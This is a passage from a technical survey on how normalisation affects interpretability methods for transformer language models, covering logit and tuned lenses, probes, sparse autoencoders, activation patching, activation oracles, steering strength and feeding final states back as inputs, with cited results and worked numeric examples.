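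The three lenses differ most in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by relative depth. On one prompt, where the model's reasoning passed from colour to Mars to the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed all three in order. The logit lens showed Mars and red in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward.

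On multi-step questions, erasing a Jacobian lens direction changed the output about twice as much as erasing the corresponding logit lens or tuned lens direction. But through most of the network, the tuned lens matched the model's next-token prediction best and the Jacobian lens matched it worst. The choice of lens therefore depends on whether a researcher wants to predict the output from a given layer or find the steps that lead to it.

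Gurnee and colleagues also found that in roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens outperforms the logit lens only because of its constant vector, and its matrix does almost nothing. At those layers, the tuned lens mostly predicts common words regardless of the state. The Jacobian lens is no more informative there, since its readings are mostly noise.

This evidence comes from the method's developers, who tested it on their own company's models. They released the code and a demonstration on open models, so others can check it. They describe the ordinary logit lens as very useful in practice, despite its errors in earlier layers.

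All three lenses can output only single tokens, so a concept such as blackmail appears as the fragment "black". To decode longer words, Gurnee and colleagues tried averaging the states just before each of about 12,700 common words. After correcting for the overall mean and covariance, they compared new states with these averages, without using the unembedding. At the final layer, the word the model went on to produce was among the top ten only 67 percent of the time. Applying the norm before the comparison helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem.

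### Very short vectors

Researchers also apply the logit lens to vectors that are not whole states, such as the output of one sublayer or a gradient. These vectors can be thousands of times shorter than a state, and the final norm does not completely cancel the length of vectors that short.

Katz and colleagues decoded gradients to study how training stores a new fact. In one example, they took the gradient that would make GPT-2 Medium complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris" instead of "Barcelona". The gradient for an MLP's output matrix has one row per neuron, and the rows differ greatly in length. The middle column below shows the vector's root mean square after LayerNorm's division, before gain and bias. These values come from the LayerNorm formula, assuming an ε of 0.00001 and a mean close to zero.

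| Length of the row | Root mean square after division | Top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.212 | 1.00 | Paris, Paris, Marse |
| 0.033 | 0.31 | ufact, Gerr, sheriff |
| 0.001 | about 0.01 | comma, the, and |
| 0 (zero vector) | 0 | comma, the, and |

"Paris" appears twice because the vocabulary has more than one token for it. In the second row of the table, "Paris" is at the bottom of the ranking because a gradient row can point either towards a token or away from it.

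The shortest row decodes to the same tokens as a vector of zeros. LayerNorm divides by √(σ² + ε), which is never smaller than about 0.003. GPT-2 Medium has 1,024 coordinates, so a vector of length 0.001 has a root mean square of about 0.00003, and the division leaves it at a hundredth of the usual size. The norm then adds its bias at full size, so the unembedding receives almost entirely the bias, which favours common tokens whatever the vector contains.

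RMSNorm has no bias in current models, so shrinking a short vector doesn't change how it ranks the tokens, except through rounding. The constant ε shrinks every coordinate by the same factor, which makes the probabilities nearly equal. Only an exact zero vector gives every token the same score.

Katz and colleagues suggest scaling such vectors up before applying the lens, a method they call the Normalized Logit Lens. In GPT-2 Medium, a vector scaled to length 1 has a root mean square of about 0.03, large enough for ε to have almost no effect. The extra scaling is harmless because, unlike running the final norm twice, it applies no gain. With this scaling, more of the decoded gradients included "Paris" or related words, and fewer included unclear tokens such as "VIDIA".

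Scaling doesn't help when a vector is exactly zero. In Katz and colleagues' setup, the gradient at the last block's MLP output is zero for every prompt token except the last, because the loss depends only on the prediction at the last token and no later attention sublayer moves information there from the other tokens.

Scaling also hides how much a vector matters. A gradient of length 0.001 barely changes the model's weights, but after scaling, its decoded words look as definite as those of a gradient a thousand times longer. Katz and colleagues therefore colour each decoded word by the vector's original length. For a sublayer's output, the logit lens likewise shows only the output's direction, so direct logit attribution better measures how much the output contributed.

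## Does normalising change what probes and sparse autoencoders find?

The logit lens decodes a state with the model's existing weights, so it must apply the final norm exactly as the model does. A probe or sparse autoencoder learns new weights from the states, and those weights can compensate for some kinds of rescaling. Researchers call at least four operations "normalising". The important difference is whether they rescale every token the same way.

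### Four operations with one name

A linear probe scores a vector x as w · x + b, with the weights w and offset b learned from labelled examples. The probe can absorb an operation on the raw state if some other weights and offset would give every token the same score without that operation.

| Operation | Formula | Can a linear probe absorb it? | Needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant for the whole dataset | x / c | Yes | The constant c |
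| Standardising each coordinate over the dataset | (x_i − m_i) / s_i | Yes | The mean m_i and standard deviation s_i of every coordinate |
| Dividing each token's vector by its own length | x / \|x\| | No | One saved number per token |
| The model's own norm | g_i · x_i / RMS(x), for RMSNorm | The gain, but not the division | The gain and one saved number per token |

If the model uses LayerNorm, a probe can also absorb the mean subtraction and the bias. Undoing the norm then requires saving two numbers per token, the mean and the divisor.

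For standardisation, the probe's new weights and offset follow from rearranging its score, with all divisions done coordinate by coordinate:

```
w · ((x − m) / s) + b  =  (w / s) · x + (b − w · (m / s))
```

The right side is a linear probe on the raw state. Dividing by length cannot be rewritten this way because the divisor changes from token to token. The following invented example shows how this can affect a probe.

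| Token | Has the property? | Raw vector | Divided by its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | Yes | (10, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | No | (6, 8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 4 | No | (6, −8) | (0.6, −0.8) |

After the division, a probe can find the property by checking whether coordinate 1 exceeds 0.8. No linear probe can find it in the raw vectors, because the point halfway between tokens 3 and 4 is (6, 0), which lies between tokens 1 and 2. But the division also makes it impossible to tell token 1 from token 2, which is easy with the raw vectors.

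Even when a probe could compensate for an operation, training may produce a different probe because most training methods penalise large weights. If a researcher divides all states by 100, the weights must be 100 times larger to give the same scores, and a penalty on squared weights becomes 10,000 times larger. Standardising each coordinate also changes which coordinates the probe can use without a large penalty, since a coordinate with large values needs only a small weight to affect the score.

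Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, standardise each coordinate over the tokens of a single response, then train a probe to predict how much each paragraph changes the model's chance of answering correctly. A fixed linear probe cannot reproduce this standardisation because the means and standard deviations differ between responses. The method suits a quantity that changes between paragraphs, but it removes anything that stays constant throughout a response.

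Scale also matters when researchers use a probe's weights to decide which coordinates are important. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues selected the 1 percent of coordinates with the largest weights in a probe that predicts success. The size of a weight depends on the units of its coordinate, and they acknowledge that their selection may overlap with coordinates that have large values. In layer 2 of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, zeroing the selected coordinates lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2 to 37.0 percent. Accuracy was 76.0 percent when they zeroed the massive activations instead, so those alone don't explain the drop.

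### Raw and normalised states compared

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of newspaper sentences. In a dependency tree, each word is linked to the word it depends on, such as an object to its verb. The probe is a matrix B that maps each word's vector to 64 numbers, fitted so that

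```
|B · (x_i − x_j)|²  ≈  number of links between words i and j in the tree
```

Vigneaux and colleagues fitted one probe at each of 26 points in the residual stream of the smallest GPT-2 model, first on raw states and then on the normalised copies that the next part of the model takes as input. They predicted each sentence's tree by joining all its words with the links that had the shortest total distance, and scored the prediction by the share of true links it recovered.

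Raw states reached their best score, 0.7755, after the attention sublayer of block 8, and normalised states reached theirs, 0.7741, one sublayer earlier. Normalised states scored 0.005 lower on average across all points. The difference exceeded 0.015 only at the deepest points, where the norm of the raw states rises sharply.

Vigneaux and colleagues explain that this comparison isolates the effect of dividing by each token's own standard deviation. The matrix B can absorb the gain and the mean subtraction, and the bias cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other. The two best scores differ by about 47 of the 33,686 links in the evaluation set. They trained only one probe per point, so a difference this small could come from chance variation in training.

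In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) compared the raw and normalised final states. They trained a small transformer, with four layers and a residual stream of 64 coordinates, on sequences made from three letters and generated by a random process with three hidden states. An observer who sees only the letters can't know the process's current state, but can calculate the probability of each one. Shai and colleagues call these probabilities the belief state.

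They fitted a linear regression, with an offset, from the model's vectors to the belief state. The mean squared error was 0.0004 for the raw final state and 0.0003 for the normalised one. Both figures are rounded to one significant digit, so the true difference could be from almost zero to 0.0002.

The final norm was unlikely to remove the belief state in this test. The model has to compute the probabilities of the next letter from the normalised final state, and in this process the belief state closely matches those probabilities. Losing it would therefore have harmed the model's predictions.

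Shai and colleagues also studied a process in which different belief states often give the same next-token probabilities. In that case, the raw final state already represented the belief state poorly, and the regression found it only when given the states of all layers together. This process therefore can't show what the final norm removes either.

These small differences may not carry over to other properties, layers or models. If all the token vectors in a study have similar lengths, dividing by length is nearly the same as dividing by one constant, which a probe can offset by rescaling its weights. The result could change if the study covers deep layers or includes first tokens, whose vectors are unusually long. Aparin and Gaintseva's probes learned little about truthfulness, toxicity or sentiment from length alone, but dividing by length could remove information about a property that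 does affect it.

Measuring how much the lengths of the hidden states vary is a quick first check. If they vary widely, or differ between the two classes, the researcher should train one probe on the raw states and another on the normalised ones.

### Reusing a standardised probe on another model

A probe trained on standardised states only works with the means and standard deviations used to train it. Tsatsos kept the probe, means and standard deviations fixed to test whether a probe for harmful requests still worked on models derived from the original model.

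The training data was XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that also contain alarming words. Tsatsos averaged the states of each prompt's last eight tokens, standardised each coordinate, and trained a logistic regression, a linear probe whose score converts to a probability. Each of four base models had two successors: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

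Tsatsos measured probe accuracy by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. Tsatsos also measured how far the safety direction, which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, had rotated in each successor.

| Base model | AUC on base model | Reasoning model: rotation | Reasoning model: change in AUC | Chat model: rotation | Chat model: change in AUC |
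|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The probes kept working despite rotations of 17 to 35 degrees. A linear probe's score depends only on the part of a state that lies along the probe's weights. Under simple assumptions, a 30-degree rotation would leave 87 percent of the separation between the classes. On the reasoning models, the transferred probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved. In these models, directions built from labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts.

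AUC can hide a problem with the decision threshold. If the successor's states have different means, using the base model's means shifts every score by the same amount. That leaves AUC unchanged but can push prompts over a fixed threshold. On 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful, the probes falsely flagged 29 to 42 percent on the base models and 38 to 68 percent on the reasoning models. At a minimum, the threshold needs recalibrating. Recomputing the means on the successor might also help, but Tsatsos does not report trying this.

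Standardisation also changes the measured angle, because it divides coordinates by different numbers. Suppose the safety direction is (10, 1) in the base model and (10, −1) in its successor. The angle between them is about 11 degrees. If the coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1, the standardised directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 90 degrees apart.

The rotations in the table use the base model's standard deviations to scale both models. Scaling each model by its own standard deviations instead changed the cosines by at most 0.013. For the reasoning model derived from Qwen2.5-32B, the average cosine is 0.861 with the base model's scaling and 0.976, or about 13 degrees, for the raw directions. The raw cosines also varied between data splits, from 0.63 to 0.99 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because a few coordinates with very large values dominate them. Tsatsos therefore doesn't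 interpret the raw cosines.

Dividing each of a standardised probe's weights by its coordinate's standard deviation converts the weights to raw units, as in the rearranged score above. The difference between two standardised states converts the opposite way, by multiplying each coordinate by its standard deviation.

### How sparse autoencoders scale their inputs

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a state x as a sum of a few learned directions. An encoder calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

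```
f  = activation(W_enc · x + b_enc)
x̂  = W_dec · f + b_dec
```

The activation function sets most features to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x, usually by minimising the squared error. The size of the inputs affects training, so developers usually rescale them first.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, multiplies all states from a given location in the model by the same fixed number. It mentions a similar method from 2024 that scales states to an average length of √d. After training, the developers build the number into the autoencoder's weights, so users can supply raw states.

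*Llama Scope* (2024), a similar collection for Llama-3.1-8B, gives formulas for this step. If the states were multiplied by S during training, both biases are divided by S afterwards. Suppose S is 0.1, and a feature reads coordinate 1 with a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.2. If that coordinate is 5 in the raw state, the feature's activation during training is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which corresponds to 3 in raw units. Changing the bias to −2 gives the same result directly from the raw state, since 5 − 2 = 3. If the activation function has a threshold, the threshold must also be divided by S.

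A dataset's mean and standard deviation can be built into the weights in the same way, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) does.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI researchers normalised each token's vector separately for autoencoders on GPT-2 small and GPT-4. They subtracted the mean of the vector's coordinates and divided the result by its length. Apart from a constant factor, this is LayerNorm without gain or bias, so (3, 4, 0, 0) and (6, 8, 0, 0) produce the same feature activations. Fixed weights can't include this step, because the length differs between tokens.

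*ScopeSAE* (2026) trains a single autoencoder on states from different layers, whose sizes vary widely. It subtracts each token's mean and divides by its standard deviation, but saves both numbers to restore the original scale later.

*Gemma Scope* also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. The model's own RMSNorm has already normalised that input, and *Gemma Scope* moves the norm's gain into the MLP's weights. It then divides the inputs by their root mean square, which changes nothing because that value is already 1 without the gain. Inputs that still include the gain would give each coordinate the wrong weight, so *Gemma Scope* provides code that loads Gemma 2 2B with the gain moved.

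### What per-token scaling changes in training

Per-token scaling stops a few very long vectors from dominating training. With raw states, a vector ten times as long as another contributes 100 times as much squared error if both have the same relative error.

Length also affects which features become active. Before its bias, an encoder's score is |x| · |w| · cos(x, w), so it depends on both the state's length and how well the state matches the feature. For a feature with w = (1, 0, 0, 0), the state (2, 0, 0, 0) is a perfect match but scores only 2. The state (30, 40, 0, 0) matches less well, with a cosine of 0.6, but scores 30. An autoencoder that keeps only the highest scores in a batch of tokens would therefore keep the second state's score ahead of the first's.

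*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) replaces this score with one based on the cosine. On tokens with very long vectors, an ordinary autoencoder's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the inputs, while the cosine version's were 0.55 times as long.

Per-token scaling does not solve the problem of a large vector shared by all states. If μ is the average state over the dataset, a feature's score before its bias is

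```
w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)
```

The first term is the same for every input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that, for randomly initialised features, the typical sizes of the two terms are proportional to the lengths of μ and x − μ. If μ has length 100 and states usually lie 10 away from it, the first term is typically ten times as large as the second, which depends on the input, so a feature may be active for every input or for none.

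Multiplying all states by one constant leaves this ratio unchanged. Subtracting each token's mean removes only the part of μ along (1, 1, …, 1), and Gupta and colleagues found that raw states have only a very small component in that direction. Standardising each coordinate subtracts μ itself, which removes the fixed term.

### Restoring the scale before using a reconstruction

Researchers often test an autoencoder by replacing a state with its reconstruction and running the rest of the model. If they scaled the state before encoding it, they must undo the scaling before inserting the reconstruction, because later blocks will add vectors of their usual size to it.

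Suppose the raw state is (30, 40, 0, 0). Dividing it by its length gives (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), which the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly. The next block then adds (0, 0, 5, 0).

| State put back | After the block | After RMSNorm with gain 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale restored | (30, 40, 5, 0) | (1.19, 1.59, 0.20, 0) |
| Scale not restored | (0.6, 0.8, 5, 0) | (0.24, 0.31, 1.96, 0) |

Without the original scale, the block's small addition dominates the state, so the autoencoder would appear to have lost most of the information even though its reconstruction had no error. After the last block, the missing scale would not matter, because the final norm discards it.

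Scaling also changes the reported reconstruction error. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs a vector of length 10 perfectly but misses a vector of length 1 by 0.5. If both vectors are first scaled to length 1, the squared error is 12.5 percent of the total squared length. In raw units, it is about 0.25 percent. OpenAI calculated its errors on scaled vectors, so those errors aren't directly comparable with errors on raw states.

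*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares several methods by undoing the scaling before measuring the error or the model's loss. It also counts each saved mean or length as an extra number alongside the active features. Counting these numbers makes the comparison fairer, because a saved length is information about the token that the features did not have to represent.

One alternative it tests keeps the original scale but removes vectors more than ten times the median length after centring from the training data. This keeps length available to the features, but the autoencoder is not trained to reconstruct the removed tokens.

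### Cosine similarity

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Dividing each token's vector by its own length therefore doesn't change the cosine, but other parts of normalisation can change it a lot.

| Operation | Two vectors | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a gain of (4, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 0, 0) and (1, −2, 0, 0) | −0.60 | 0.60 |
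| Subtract each vector's own mean | (11, 10, 10, 10) and (10, 11, 10, 10) | 0.998 | −0.33 |
| Subtract a dataset average of (10, 0, 0, 0) | (10, 1, 0, 0) and (10, −1, 0, 0) | 0.98 | −1 |
| Leave out one very large coordinate | (100, 3, 4, 0) and (100, 4, −3, 0) | 0.998 | 0 |

Subtracting each vector's own mean usually changes little in real language models. The dataset average and the large coordinates are a bigger concern, because either can make all states look similar even though they differ in their other coordinates. LayerNorm's bias can have the same effect, because it adds the same vector to every token.

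In Llama and Qwen2 models, the last entry of `hidden_states` includes the final norm's gain, while the entry before it is raw. In a plot of the similarity between consecutive entries, an apparent change of direction in the last block may therefore come partly from the gain. Dividing the last entry by the gain first avoids this.

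## What goes wrong when a state is moved into another computation?

Many experiments take a hidden state from one place and insert it into another prompt, at another layer, at the model's input, or into a different model. The layers that receive it were trained on vectors with a particular length, average and balance of sizes across coordinates. A raw state from the right place has these properties, but a state that has passed through the final norm usually doesn't.

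### Copying between two runs at the same layer

Ordinary activation patching is the safest transfer. A researcher runs one model on two prompts and replaces a token's raw state after block l in the second run with a token's raw state after block l in the first. The state needs no rescaling, because the same blocks produced it and the next block normally receives vectors of this kind. Tokens with massive activations are an exception. Copying the first token's state to a later position, for example, could insert a vector about ten times too long, even though both states come from the same layer.

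The same method works between a model and a fine-tuned copy of it. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, fine-tuned Show-o2, a model that generates text and images, so that its states would produce more accurate pictures of objects in short stories. They replaced the state of one word at every layer of the original model with the corresponding state from the fine-tuned copy. The original model answered 41 of 56 questions about the stories correctly without the new states and 47 to 49 with them.

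A correctly copied state can still have no effect if it is inserted at too late a layer. In another test, Braun and colleagues took the state of a word such as "elephant" from an ordinary sentence and used it to replace the state of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing", at the same layer. BAGEL, a model with 28 blocks, drew the right object for all 12 test words when the state was inserted at layer 8, for eight words at layer 12, and for none from layer 16 onwards. BAGEL draws with a second set of weights that reads the request at every layer, so a late insertion leaves most of what those weights read unchanged. This probably explains the failure.

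### Two errors in a normalised state

If a researcher inserts the normalised state instead of the raw one, the final norm's gain will have changed its direction. With a gain of (2, 1, 1, 1), the final norm turns (3, 4, 0, 0) into (2.4, 1.6, 0, 0), which points about 19 degrees away from the original. The next sublayer's norm rescales this vector but can't restore its original direction.

The state's length is also wrong, which is easier to overlook because length doesn't affect the next sublayer's output. But the model then adds that output, at full size, to a state that may be much too short.

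Suppose a sublayer's output is perpendicular to the state and 0.2 times as long as a state usually is at that layer. The angle by which it turns the state is

```
angle = arctan( 0.2 / (length of the inserted state, relative to the usual length) )
```

The last column of the table applies eight such outputs, all perpendicular to the state and to one another.

| Relative length of the inserted state | Turn after one output | Turn after eight outputs |
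|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 53° | 75° |
| 0.5 | 22° | 49° |
| 1 | 11° | 29° |
| 3 | 4° | 11° |

These angles are illustrative, not measured. In a real model, outputs aren't exactly perpendicular, and once the state has turned too far, later sublayers write something different because their input has changed. But the example shows how a state can enter a layer with the right direction and lose it within a few blocks.

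A state that is too long has the opposite problem. Many models that answer questions about images use a separate encoder to turn the image into vectors and a small network, called a projector, to pass these to a language model as if they were tokens. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) reports that in several such models, the image vectors are much longer than the text vectors and therefore change more slowly from layer to layer, which it calls "representational inertia". Adding a carefully initialised LayerNorm after the projector brings the image vectors close to the length of the text vectors, which suits the layers that receive them. In LLaVA-1.5, this improved results on a wide range of benchmarks.

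### Drawing what a state contains

Braun and colleagues studied unified models, which process text and generate images in one system. When asked on which continent the biggest land animal lives, such a model can answer "Africa" without writing "elephant". To see whether it represents an elephant along the way, they inserted the raw state of the word "animal" in place of "thing" in a drawing request and let the model draw. They also measured what happens when the inserted state has first passed through the final norm.

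Their method, the V-LENS, first adapts the state h from layer l to the insertion layer R:

```
x = h − μ_l
v = μ_R + s_R · (D·x) / |D·x|
```

Here μ_l and μ_R are the average states at the two layers. D multiplies each coordinate by the ratio of its typical spread at layer R to its typical spread at layer l. s_R is the median distance between a state at layer R and μ_R, so the inserted vector v lies at a typical distance from the average of its new layer. These statistics come from plain text unrelated to the test questions. They exclude the first four tokens of each passage, which keeps unusually long first-token states out of the averages.

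The full study covers six models, but the comparison with the final norm uses only BAGEL, Show-o2 and SenseNova-U1. The test contains 72 questions with an unnamed object and 40 words with two meanings, such as "seal". Each of those words appears twice in a sentence, once in each meaning, and a second version of the sentence reverses the order of the meanings. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it answered correctly in text. They took hidden states from two words per question, at six or seven layers, and made three drawings from each state.

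Three other vision-language models judged the drawings by choosing among six options: the intended object, the word's own or other meaning, three unrelated objects, and none of these. A state succeeds if most judges choose the intended object in at least two of its three drawings. A question counts as a success if any of its states succeeds, and a sentence does if each occurrence of the word shows its own meaning at some layer. In a separate check of the study's judging method, three people each rated 600 pictures and agreed with the judges on at least 88 percent of them.

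Each cell in the table gives the number of questions and then the number of sentences that succeeded. The column headings give the totals. The score is the average of the six success rates.

| Inserted vector | BAGEL (of 35 and 80) | Show-o2 (of 30 and 80) | SenseNova-U1 (of 39 and 80) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-LENS | 10 and 42 | 15 and 59 | 8 and 44 | 0.467 |
| Raw state, unchanged | 10 and 48 | 8 and 52 | 8 and 54 | 0.45 |
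| State after the final norm | 0 and 0 | 9 and 41 | 1 and 0 | 0.140 |
| State after the final norm, length corrected | 0 and 0 | 12 and 51 | 1 and 3 | 0.183 |
| The word alone, without its state | 0 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.02 |

The unchanged raw state did almost as well as the V-LENS, although it was copied into a different layer in most cases. So in these models, changing layers does little damage compared with applying the final norm. In BAGEL and SenseNova-U1, the normalised state did no better than the word alone. The gap between the V-LENS and the normalised state is much larger than chance variation would explain, with a 95 percent interval of 0.266 to 0.389.

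The normalised states were 0.15 times as long as ordinary states at the insertion layer in BAGEL, 0.08 to 0.10 times in SenseNova-U1, and 0.36 to 0.51 times in Show-o2. Show-o2 had the smallest mismatch and did best. The state also enters Show-o2 just before the last block, so few later additions can change its direction.

The design favours raw states in one respect, because the researchers chose each insertion layer by testing where a raw state, copied at the same layer, still produced the right picture. A normalised state might have worked better at another layer, though nothing in the results suggests that it would have done as well as a raw one.

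Pictures revealed unnamed objects more often than decoding into words did. In a related test with up to 16 questions per model, the V-LENS showed the object in at least two thirds of the questions when applied to the last word of the object's description at the insertion layer. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens ranked the object among their ten most likely words in at most four questions per model.

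### Why correcting the length did not help much

The length-corrected version sets the normalised state u to length s_R and adds the average of the insertion layer:

```
v = μ_R + s_R · u / |u|
```

This removes the mismatch in size but leaves two errors in direction. The gain has reweighted the coordinates, and u still contains the average of the layer it came from.

In this invented example, the average state is (10, 0, 0, 0) at the source layer and (20, 0, 0, 0) at the insertion layer. The usual distance from the average is 10, and every coordinate has the same spread at both layers. The state being moved is (10, 3, 4, 0). Subtracting the source layer's average leaves (0, 3, 4, 0), the part that distinguishes this state from others.

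| Treatment | Inserted vector |
|---|---|
| V-LENS | (20, 6, 8, 0) |
| Final norm with gain 1, length corrected | (28.9, 2.7, 3.6, 0) |
| Final norm with gain (1, 1, 3, 1), length corrected | (26.3, 1.9, 7.5, 0) |

In the second row, the source average takes up most of the allotted length, and the distinctive part shrinks from 10 to about 4.5. In the third row, the gain also changes the ratio of coordinate 2 to coordinate 3 from 3:4 to 1:4.

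Another experiment by Braun and colleagues suggests that the leftover average matters a great deal. They ran the V-LENS without subtracting the source average or applying the final norm. It found the object in 0 of 35 questions in BAGEL, 12 of 30 in Show-o2, and 1 of 39 in SenseNova-U1, the same counts as for the length-corrected normalised state. Leaving out the insertion layer's average was about as harmful (0, 11 and 1), while leaving out the separate scaling of each coordinate did little harm (9, 13 and 7).

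The result therefore can't show how much of the damage came from the gain. BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 also have separate norms for text and image generation, and the researchers applied the one for image generation. Its gain may suit a text state less well than the text model's gain. Show-o2 has one shared norm, and correcting the length helped most there. Two more runs would separate the causes: one that divides by the root mean square without applying the gain, and one that subtracts the source average before applying the gain.

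The final norm was reasonable to test because Diffusion Lens, a 2024 method, applies it to a text encoder's intermediate states to generate images from them. But Diffusion Lens passes the normalized state to a separate image generator, in place of the encoder's usual output. In the unified models, the state goes back into the middle of the transformer.

### Asking a model about a state in words

The V-LENS adapts an idea from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*. They insert a state into a new prompt that encourages the model to describe it in text. For example, they follow several pairs of the form "word → word" with a placeholder, replace the placeholder's state, and let the model complete the pattern. The general operation is

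```
state at layer l* of the new prompt  ←  f( state at layer l of the old prompt )
```

The function f can leave the state unchanged or apply a learned map. When f leaves the state unchanged, *Patchscopes* does not correct the state's length, so it will usually be too long if moved to an earlier layer and too short if moved to a later one. A state that is too long changes little in the new computation, which may help if the aim is to preserve it, but one that is too short is quickly altered by what the new prompt adds.

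From layer 10 upwards, the pattern prompt predicted the model's next token better than both the logit lens and a learned linear map. This held in all four models tested, which had 6 to 13 billion parameters. As the researchers point out, later blocks can add information, so a good description doesn't prove that everything in it came from the state.

Raw and normalised states can be confused when following the notation in *Patchscopes*. *Patchscopes* writes the model's prediction as the unembedding multiplied by the last layer's state, with no norm between them, so that state must be the normalised one. However, the learned map is a regression from an earlier state to the last layer's state, and its output should go straight to the unembedding if the regression's targets are normalised, but must pass through the final norm first if they are raw. Anyone who reimplements the method needs to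 decide which applies.

Models can also learn to answer questions about inserted states. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this approach as LatentQA in 2024, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models on a wider range of such questions. Their oracle receives a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After its second block, the oracle adds one vector v to the state h of each placeholder:

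```
h' = h + |h| · v / |v|
```

The vectors come from the residual stream at 25, 50 and 75 percent of the model's depth, so the final norm has not been applied to them. Dividing by |v| removes the source vector's length, and multiplying by |h| gives the added vector the length of the state already there. The same oracle can therefore accept states from different depths, differences between two states, and directions from a sparse autoencoder.

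Karvonen and colleagues first tried LatentQA's method, which replaces the placeholder's state instead of adding to it. During training, the placeholder states arriving at the insertion point grew to 20 times their normal length when that point was after the first block, and to 100,000 times when it was after the second. The growth after the second block occurred in all the models they tested. They do not explain it, but replacement discards whatever the early blocks wrote at the placeholder, so the training loss may have done little to keep that vector at a normal size. Adding a length-matched vector solved the problem.

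Other oracles scale their inputs differently. For Claude Haiku 3.5, Karvonen and colleagues replace the state at the first layer with a vector scaled to a constant length. The oracles in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) add a state from layer 18 back at layer 18, with a fixed coefficient of 1. This state needs no length matching because it comes from the same layer of nearly the same model, so its length is already suitable. But training also included states from about 25 and 75 percent of the depth, and if those enter at layer 18 too, the shallower ones probably receive less weight. Differences between oracles from different papers may therefore partly reflect their scaling rules.

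### How strong is a steering vector?

Adding a vector to the stream to change a model's behaviour is called steering, and the oracle's formula is one way to set its strength. The alternatives are

```
fixed strength:     h' = h + α · v
relative strength:  h' = h + c · |h| · v / |v|
```

When a vector is added to the stream at a fixed strength α, its effect depends on the stream's norm at that layer. The norm usually grows with depth, so the same α can be overwhelming in an early layer and have almost no effect in a late one. A search for the best layer with α fixed therefore confounds a layer's importance with the stream's norm there.

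With a relative strength, a perpendicular vector instead turns every state by the same angle, which is 45 degrees for c = 1 and 63 degrees for c = 2. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes several changes meant to reduce vague and invented answers, including a larger inserted vector, better training conversations, and states from several layers. An overall improvement therefore wouldn't show how much the larger vector contributed.

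Length matching can save much manual tuning. Karvonen and colleagues compared their oracle with a method that also describes the difference between a model and its fine-tuned version, partly by steering, and that method tunes its strength over about 100 trial generations. But matching brings problems of its own:

- It hides how large the source vector was. If fine-tuning barely changed a state, the tiny difference becomes as long as a major one, and an oracle may describe noise as if it were meaningful.
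- A massive activation can use up the available length and leave little for the other coordinates, as it does in a norm. Subtracting the layer's average first, as the V-LENS does, would largely prevent this if the large value is similar for all tokens.
- The first token may have an unusually long state, so a relative strength adds an equally long vector there. With a fixed strength, the same token hardly changes.

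Strength also affects the length of the resulting state. Adding a perpendicular vector with c = 1 makes the state about 41 percent longer, which reduces the effect of what later blocks write. Some methods scale the state back to its original length, but in Aparin and Gaintseva's tests of strong steering, rescaling produced less fluent text.

### Feeding the last state back into the model

A language model normally converts its last state into a token and then looks up that token's embedding as the next input. Some systems skip the token and use the state itself, so the model can continue reasoning without writing words. The state then has to work as input to the first block, which normally receives embeddings.

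*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduces Coconut, which uses the normalised final state. The paper explains that such states are "not too large in magnitude". This is sensible, since the raw final state can be far longer than an embedding. But the normalised state may still have the wrong length. With a gain of 1, its length is 64 in Llama-3-8B, whereas the lengths of the embeddings are learned in training.

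Coconut works despite this because it trains the model to use the fed-back states. Training replaces written reasoning steps with these states in stages, and gradients flow through them, so the model can learn to use vectors that would be unusual inputs for a model without this training. Coconut's success doesn't show that an ordinary model can use its own normalised final state as an embedding.

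LatentMAS, a system by Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, does this without training. Its equations multiply the last state directly by the unembedding, so the state they describe is the normalised one. Before feeding it back, LatentMAS applies a fixed matrix:

```
e = h · W_a,   where  W_a ≈ W_out⁺ · W_in
```

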